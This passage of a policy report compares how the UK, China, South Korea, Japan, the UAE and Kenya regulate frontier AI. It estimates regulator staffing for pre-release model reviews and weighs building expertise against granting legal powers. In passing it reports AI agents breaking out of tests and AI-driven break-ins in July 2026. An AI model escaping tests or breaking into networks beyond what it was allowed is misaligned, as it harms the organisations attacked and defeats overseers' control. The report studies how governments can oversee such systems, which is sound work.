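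The study records each body's formal powers, but not its staff, its budget or whether it uses those powers. It leaves out defense and national security, where many rules are secret. The researchers based their four subjects partly on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's good coverage. They also chose the twenty places deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

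### The United Kingdom

Britain started with expertise and has not yet added legal power. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee stresses that UK AISI, though skilled, is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, there is no guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if officials think a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of a power to stop a model and the lack of controls on internal use.

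The institute's access to major American models before their release has already proved unreliable. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that the institute had "once again" been given such access, which implies that it had been without it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the new tests followed work with both the developers and the US government. Britain therefore seems to depend on the cooperation of both. A British statute could require developers to provide their models, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding them to do so.

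In the UK, binding powers belong to regulators of particular fields. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the financial regulators supervise banks. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. The financial regulators can require a bank to prepare for attacks by AI agents, but they have no comparable power over the developer of the model used in an attack.

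No frontier AI bill has changed this. An earlier Labour government promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and a legal basis for the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The King mentioned no further regulation of AI when he announced the government's 37 bills on May 13, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that one bill would instead let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

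In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament, drafted by the advocacy group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the ban would cover any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can displace or circumvent human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

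The nearest thing to a government measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centers and companies that manage IT for others. Ministers are considering whether the same system could collect reports of AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the duty might fall only on the victims of an incident. A hospital would then have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer, which has the records of what the agent did, would not.

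On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that international principles should come before a national AI law. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves the public. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models and defending public services against cyberattacks.

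According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government has no timetable for an AI bill, though Burnham accepts that some safeguards may be needed before the summit. Waiting makes sense for rules that only work if other countries adopt them, such as limits on AI systems that build their successors, but less so for whistleblower protection or a duty to report incidents, which Parliament could pass on its own. The government has also promised to support private companies that verify developers' claims, but has not yet proposed licensing them or requiring anyone to use them.

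### China

China has to regulate companies close to the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American models. The Chinese government's main rules apply when a company offers AI to the public.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for people in mainland China. Seven agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it is not designed to be independent of the country's leaders.

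Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which includes most general-purpose chatbots. The developer applies to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews the documents and passes them to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model already on the CAC's list goes through a simpler registration with its local office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 105. A company is not supposed to launch its chatbot until the process is complete, so in practice filing works much like a license.

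A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The last requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question.

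Tests like these suit a regulator with many local offices, because an official can check a pass rate without knowing how the model works. They would reveal much less about the dangers that most concern Western governments, because the 31 risks are mainly about what a model says, including attacks on the political system, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could answer all the questions acceptably and still be able to break into a company's network. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance rather than a requirement.

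The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether a service can open, but it leaves some of the work to others. A national standards committee, in which companies and research institutes take part, writes the technical requirements. A developer may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator.

It also has strong rights to information afterwards. Under Article 19, a company under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how people labeled it and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. A company that finds illegal content must stop producing it, retrain the model and report the matter. Officials can suspend a service for serious violations and arrange to block foreign services that break the rules.

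China's measures are weakest on internal deployment, because Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A research model like the one in OpenAI's July incident would fall outside them, though a break-in would still violate China's general cybersecurity law. The measures also do little about what happens abroad when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights.

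### South Korea

South Korea has the most complete AI law of any country in the study by Schwab and colleagues, apart from those covered by EU law. Its AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree took effect on January 22, 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the system and also promotes the industry, a conflict of interest much like the US Commerce Department's. A committee under the president coordinates national strategy.

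Korea's strictest duties are in Article 32. The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. A system is covered only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have a severe impact. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would normally face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

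By the study's criterion, no Korean company had trained a model above 10^26 operations by the end of July, so any developer covered by Article 32 would at first be foreign. The act deals with this by requiring large foreign companies, such as those that average a million Korean users a day, to appoint a representative in Korea who can answer the ministry's questions.

The minister can demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to stop or correct a violation. But the largest fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The imaginary developer with $40 billion in annual sales would take in that much in about 16 seconds. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, so late in 2026 companies still faced little financial risk. A company may obey anyway to keep its Korean customers and avoid the embarrassment of a public order, but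 the act does very little to deter one willing to risk both.

Reporting is another gap. Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in either the act or the decree. In the summer the government was consulting on a notice that might partly fill this gap for developers above the computing threshold. Under separate guidelines, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that has spread, or may spread, through the financial system. Because they include incidents that have not yet spread, the guidelines cover near misses better than most rules elsewhere, but they are voluntary.

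Korea's AI safety institute is part of a state-funded research organization and, like Britain's, has no enforcement powers. But the ministry can act on the institute's findings if they reveal a violation, whereas Britain has no comparable law that would let a regulator act against a frontier developer.

Article 30 of the Korean act, which covers outside checks, does not seem to require companies to have their AI evaluated. It lets the government support private testing and certification, and tells companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, to make an effort to get certified beforehand. A company that tried and failed would probably not have broken it. Schwab and colleagues' detailed findings count Article 30 as a binding duty to evaluate a model, but their abstract, which reports no such duty outside the EU, seems closer to the truth.

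### Japan

Japan also has an AI statute, but it gives officials hardly any power to punish. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, set up a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties.

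Schwab and colleagues count 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law, presumably because the act concerns AI as a whole. An expert they interviewed thinks this understates the pressure on companies, which take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for security, which named no company, though everybody knew which supplier the government meant.

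The guidance gets much of its force from government purchasing. A June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI sets testing requirements for suppliers to the government. Officials go through a checklist, and they verify the system before it goes into use and again after a major update. A supplier that refuses can lose the contract, although it breaks no law. Government bodies and their suppliers must also report AI incidents within the government.

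The claim about obedience should be treated with some caution because it comes from one anonymous expert. It is plausible for a Japanese company that deals with the same ministry for decades and needs its goodwill. An American developer that sells subscriptions online and seeks no public contracts has less to lose. Schwab and colleagues report similar effects in Chile, where chatbots on commercial sites began to identify themselves as AI after a consumer agency recommended it, although companies had at first resisted. That change was easy to make, however, and a request to postpone a profitable model for a month would be a harder test of whether companies obey without a legal duty.

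Japan's AI safety institute is part of a government IT agency. It develops testing methods but has no binding powers. Companies mostly assess themselves against the official guidelines. If a developer refused to fix a dangerous model, the government could advise it again, name it publicly and stop buying from it. Any stronger step would need another law.

### AI bodies in the United Arab Emirates and Kenya

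The United Arab Emirates has done roughly the opposite of Britain. It has two AI bodies with enforcement powers, one of them the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which it established in June 2026. But Schwab and colleagues found only two binding rules on general-purpose AI, both of them data-protection rules that apply inside Dubai's international financial center. None of the country's 32 provisions requires anyone to report a serious incident. Rules for the new authority to enforce may still be coming, since the study ended within weeks of its creation.

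A Kenyan Senate bill from February 2026 would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, put mandatory duties on AI providers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. At the end of July the bill was still in committee, and Kenya had no binding AI law. Even if the bill passed, the office would have to compete with institutes in much richer countries to hire people who could assess a foreign frontier model. Registering providers and investigating complaints from Kenyan users would be more realistic first tasks.

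### Regulating models or only their use

In January 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged AI safety advocates in countries without frontier developers to turn from global governance to national interests in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht considers attempts from these countries to restrain frontier development marginal at best and now counterproductive.

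Leicht argues that the government of a country without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. In his view, political pressure could easily weaken the EU's enforcement against American companies, and the EU has already repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act. The US government regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so no international agreement will bind it against its will. The EU's earlier technology rules spread abroad partly because few politicians in Washington were paying attention, but they are paying attention now. A country without a frontier developer also suffers the disruption from AI while receiving few of the profits and little of the tax.

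*The Race Worth Winning* (2026), by Leicht and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, argues that countries without a frontier developer can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a later interview, published by Tom Reed, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. That would give them a developer within their own jurisdiction and remove much of the present difficulty of regulating companies based elsewhere. Few governments writing a law in the next year or two will be able to count on having such a developer.

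Most governments already do roughly what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and only 24 on what a model is able to do. They accept that this may be a sensible choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. But they disagree with Leicht about what is still possible, arguing that a country can give its testing institute some legal power, or set a deadline for incident reports, without waiting for a treaty or Washington's approval.

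Rules on use also have limits. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, which the developer controls. A country can punish the person who makes the images and the website that hosts them, but only after the model has produced them. Nor would a rule for customers have protected the victims of the July 2026 break-ins, who had not chosen to use the models that attacked them.

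Much of the dispute is over whether a foreign developer will change its model for a country whose market it could give up. Joël Christoph points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. European rules would then produce more paperwork without making the model safer elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, is more optimistic because the EU's code of practice applies its safety measures to the model. A separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it everywhere.

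Both arguments depend on the size of the market. The EU can probably get a developer to change a model, because losing European customers would cost the developer billions. If Kenya demanded the same change, the developer might withdraw, and Kenyans would lose a useful product without the model changing. A small country has a better chance with demands that require little work from the developer, such as copies of test results already prepared for Brussels. The country could also send its own incident records to the EU AI Office, which has the power to question the developer. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on Iradukunda, warn that the partner with more resources in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

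Several governments could also agree to require the same evidence from companies that sell AI to the public sector, which would give developers a reason to produce it wherever they are based. Leicht distinguishes this kind of condition from one that favors domestic suppliers, which he sees as a step toward harmful protectionism.

Leicht wrote in January, before the EU could use its enforcement powers. The European Commission has since sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans to investigate both. That weakens the claim that Europe would not dare to act, though the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer or taken a model off the market.

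It still seems right for most countries without a frontier developer to start by regulating how AI is used, because their existing regulators can enforce rules on banks, hospitals and public agencies. They could then add a few duties for the developers that sell to those institutions, mainly to report serious incidents and hand over existing test results. Britain could ask for more, since its AI Security Institute finds flaws that developers want to know about. A legal right of access to models would be most useful if Britain also had an agreement with the US government that kept those models available to it.

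## How one answer limits the others

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute had the staff to test the model. Hiring more would not have helped, because Britain had let developers decide whether to give the institute access.

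Other choices depend on one another in similar ways. Five of these dependencies matter most for a frontier regulator, and each has exceptions that may offer a cheaper way to meet the same need.

### Five dependencies and their exceptions

Approval before release needs enough staff to review every model on time. The FDA, the American drug regulator, provides the best evidence. In 1987 its median time to approve a new drug was 29 months. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees, and within two years the median was 17 months, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. Research summarized in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* attributes the faster reviews to the extra staff the fees paid for, rather than to the source of the money. Even with the extra staff, reviews took longer when the agency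 had more work.

Zimbabwe's medicines regulator is a partial exception. In 2019 its full reviews took 624 days, partly because it had too few experienced reviewers. But when it could verify a World Health Organization assessment instead of doing its own, approval took 125 days, as *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* reports. A small staff can therefore run an approval system if it can rely on somebody else's review. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the WHO's assessments so far, so a government would have to rely on another government's review.

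Private verification needs a supervisor able to catch a bad verifier. Having two verifiers examine the same developer might reduce the expertise the supervisor needs. In the last phase of ARI's blueprint, the developer picks one verifier for each kind of risk and the government assigns another, and a marked difference between their findings leads to a review. An official with modest expertise can see that two reports disagree. But somebody still has to work out which is right, and two verifiers that use the same poor test will agree. ARI therefore proposes that government examiners permanently do a share of the examinations for every kind of risk.

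If companies are to get fair treatment from a regulator with wide discretion, it must be independent and they must have a right of appeal. Such a regulator can be effective without these safeguards, as in China, where companies comply with the internet authority's decisions although it has little independence and they have little right of appeal. Wide discretion does less damage where officials can't punish anyone, as in Japan.

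*Trump v. Slaughter* made it hard for a US regulator to be independent, so US designs have to rely more on appeals. ARI would let senior officials stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the evening of June 15 to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The actual shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count. The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override such an order.

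A regulator with broad information rights must be able to handle what it receives securely. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting on May 29, but the EU first had to set up a way to receive it safely. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The security arrangements probably explain only part of the longer wait for Anthropic's model, because the US export controls came between the offer and the testing.

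A regulator could start collecting less dangerous information while it was still building a facility secure enough for model weights. For example, ARI wants developers to report every quarter how much of their computing goes to AI systems that do research on their own, and what share of those systems' output a person checks. These figures would not give anyone a weapon if they leaked, though they might help a competitor.

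Vague statutes need expert regulators and tolerant courts. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system for AI models that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Yet no court intervened when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, because the company cooperated. Officials can use a legally doubtful power as long as companies prefer cooperating to suing, but the arrangement could collapse the first time a company refuses.

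### The staff needed for thirty reviews a year

The cost of approval depends heavily on what the regulator reviews. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Five developers each release six models a year, so there are 30 models to review. Each review takes four specialists six weeks, or 24 specialist-weeks. Each specialist can spend 40 weeks a year on reviews, after holidays, training and other duties. The regulator needs

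(30 × 4 × 6) ÷ 40 = 18 specialists

In remarks reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Representative Lori Trahan argued that the federal government cannot verify every AI model itself and should not try. On these assumptions, the government could review every model that the leading companies release if it could hire 18 suitable people.

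Her argument is stronger for internal models. If each developer also starts using six models a year that it never releases, the work doubles and the regulator needs 36 specialists. It could need many more, because engineers often retrain an internal model or give it new permissions. The law would have to specify which changes require another review.

Suppose instead that private verifiers review the 30 released models. Government specialists spend two specialist-weeks on each report (60 in total), redo one review in five from the beginning (144), and spend 20 specialist-weeks inspecting each of three verifiers (60). That adds up to 264 specialist-weeks, or about seven people. However, the verifiers need 18 specialists of their own, so the country needs 25 experts instead of 18. Delegation helps if private firms can attract people whom the government can't, but it makes a national shortage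 of experts worse.

A risk trigger also reduces the government's work. David Sacks said that Trump's June order was meant only for models with a meaningful step-change in hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. If one specialist spends a week screening each release and a third of the releases need a full review, the total is 270 specialist-weeks, again about seven people. That is fewer than if every release got a full review, but a model that the screener wrongly passes gets no further examination.

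| Government specialists needed (assumed figures) | Released models only | Released and internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Government reviews every model | 18 | 36 |
| Verifiers review every model, and government checks their work | 7, plus 18 at the verifiers | 12, plus 36 at the verifiers |
| Government screens every model and reviews a third | 7 | 14 |

The results depend on the assumption that each review takes 24 specialist-weeks. The American testing center has done dozens of evaluations with a small staff, so many of them presumably took much less time. But a regulator that can block a product needs evidence that will hold up in court, and gathering it takes longer than writing an advisory report.

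### When releases arrive together

Eighteen specialists are enough only if developers release models at a steady pace, and they often don't. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Suppose the regulator hires 21 specialists, which keeps four teams of four at work all year. They can complete about 34 reviews a year, more than the 30 they need to do. If a model arrives every 12 days or so, no developer has to wait for a team. The delay grows quickly when several arrive in the same week, even if the teams have no other work:

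| Models submitted in the same week | Average time to a decision | Time to the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 7.2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 10 | 10.8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 15 | 14.4 weeks | 24 weeks |

To decide on ten models within six weeks, the regulator would need ten teams and a staff of 52. Legislatures are unlikely to pay for a staff that would be busy with reviews only about a third of the time.

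The law therefore has to settle what happens when the regulator is late. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government's testing center missed the deadline. With an eight-week deadline and ten models submitted at once, six would be released before their reviews were finished. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this rule would bind companies least when the center was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. Four more weeks would be enough to review eight of the ten. If the regulator also started with the models that looked most dangerous, the two it didn't reach would probably be the least dangerous.

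Without a deadline, developers would bear the whole delay. The last two models would wait 12 weeks before anyone started examining them, and by then their developers might have newer models ready.

### A country that hosts the developers

Two hypothetical countries, Arden and Belmar, have very different resources. Arden hosts all five developers, and its legislature can pass detailed laws and fund them. Belmar hosts no developers and can spare five specialists from its small civil service.

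| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | New statute | Existing laws, plus a short statute on incidents and test results |
| Body | Office in an existing department, with a duty to publish its findings | Existing cybersecurity agency |
| Expertise | 36 specialists, plus lawyers and investigators | Five specialists |
| Monitoring | Supervisors for each company, incident reports and tests | Incident reports and other countries' findings |
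| Delegation | Verifiers later, after trials alongside government testers | Reliance on at least two foreign testing bodies |
| Sanctions | Hold on a release, short emergency orders and fines | Loss of public contracts, and limits on use by banks and hospitals |
| What the statute fixes | Powers, deadlines and appeals, but not the tests | A few detailed duties |

Arden's main advantage is that its courts can reach the companies' staff and records, so it can regulate internal models too. Reviewing all 60 models would take at least 36 specialists. With a risk trigger, Arden needs 14, but it hires 21 so that it can keep four teams working when several models arrive together. It adds three supervisors for each company, which brings the technical staff to 36.

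Even that staff could fall behind, so Arden chooses a waiting period in which the regulator can put a release on hold, rather than requiring approval for every model. In an emergency, officials can also stop a model at once but must go to court within 72 hours. That requirement makes it less important that the head of government can dismiss the regulator's director. The statute leaves the tests and the trigger to the regulator because the regulator's staff will understand them.

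In return, Arden gives up a full review of 40 of the 60 models. If a new kind of danger doesn't set off the trigger, Arden's specialists may never look closely at the model. Officials also can't keep a model offline for weeks on secret evidence, since they have to show a judge what they know. The legislature loses some control over how strict the tests are.

### A country that hosts none

Belmar's five specialists could complete about eight full reviews a year if they did nothing else. With 30 releases a year, the backlog would grow by about 22 models annually. Belmar therefore cannot base approval on its own tests, even if its legislature wants it to.

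Belmar can use other people's work, as Zimbabwe's medicines regulator does. If one specialist spends a week reviewing the existing test results for each release, this takes 30 weeks a year, less than one person's time. The other four specialists can respond to incidents and help the regulators of banks and hospitals decide where a model is safe to use. Belmar could also seek help from abroad. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to deepen its partnership with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety in June.

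Belmar's short statute requires large suppliers to report serious incidents and hand over test results they have already prepared for other governments. It uses precise rules because applying a broad standard would require more experts. The country never asks for model weights, so it does not have to pay for a highly secure facility.

Belmar gives up any control over what happens inside the companies and its own judgment of whether a model is dangerous. It can also lose access to a model overnight because of a foreign dispute, as Fable 5's users abroad did in June. Borrowed expertise is no more secure. If Belmar had relied only on UK AISI in September, it would have had no findings on Mythos 5.1 before the model launched, so it needs agreements with at least two testing bodies.

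### Expertise first or powers first

A country that has chosen a workable set of answers still has to put them into effect in some order. The United Kingdom built expertise first and has not yet passed a law, while the EU passed its law first.

The best argument for the British order is that skill brought access sooner than a statute did. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI tested it. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to the company but had no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Developers had a reason to cooperate with UK AISI because it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and companies used its findings to strengthen their systems, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. Officials who have done this work are also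 likely to write a better law, because they know which tests are useful and what access those tests require.

But this access was fragile. After the release of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US. The block can't have been complete, since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. By October 12 it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

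A British law could not have overruled the US government, so the episode is weaker evidence for legislating first than it may appear. The greater danger is that Parliament never gives the institute legal powers. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain might legislate if the voluntary arrangements stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. On that reasoning, Parliament can put off granting those powers for longer if the institute does its job well.

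The EU's order avoids this problem. A developer covered by the AI Act can't withdraw from it, and the AI Office, despite its small staff, was able to send binding questions within a month of getting its powers. In the spring, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would use those powers to get access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA did get Mythos 5 a month after the powers took effect, though the Commission has not said whether they were the reason. A law also gives legislators grounds to demand more staff. Brando Benifei, Parliament's former negotiator on the Act, told AFP that the Office needed more resources, technical staff and operational independence, as The New Indian Express reports.

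Legislating first also has drawbacks. The EU wrote its research exemption before AI agents had broken out of tests, and may now have to defend a broad reading of it in court. A regulator with few experts is also more likely to lose an early case, and the ruling could restrict its powers for years. In a federation, the national legislature may override state laws before the national regulator can do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the main danger in OpenAI's blueprint, because Congress can override California's law in a single vote but would need years to develop the tests meant to replace it.

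Some powers need more preparation than others. A few people can send information requests and read the answers, and what they learn helps the regulator design tests and decide whom to hire. Requiring approval takes the whole review staff from the first day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding requirements in stages, with developers first notifying the government of large training runs, later submitting risk assessments, and perhaps eventually needing permission. In the United States, even simple questions could take time, because the steps that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists for approving a standard government questionnaire add up to 190 days. The paper recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from these steps.

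OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation mandatory only once the testing center had enough expertise and capacity. That condition is sensible but easy to abuse, since a government that opposed the duty could keep the center too small to meet it. A better law would set a date for each step, fund the staff in advance and allow one short postponement. In Arden, the duty to report could begin once the first half-dozen employees were in place, and the waiting period could begin a year or two later, once all four review teams were in place.
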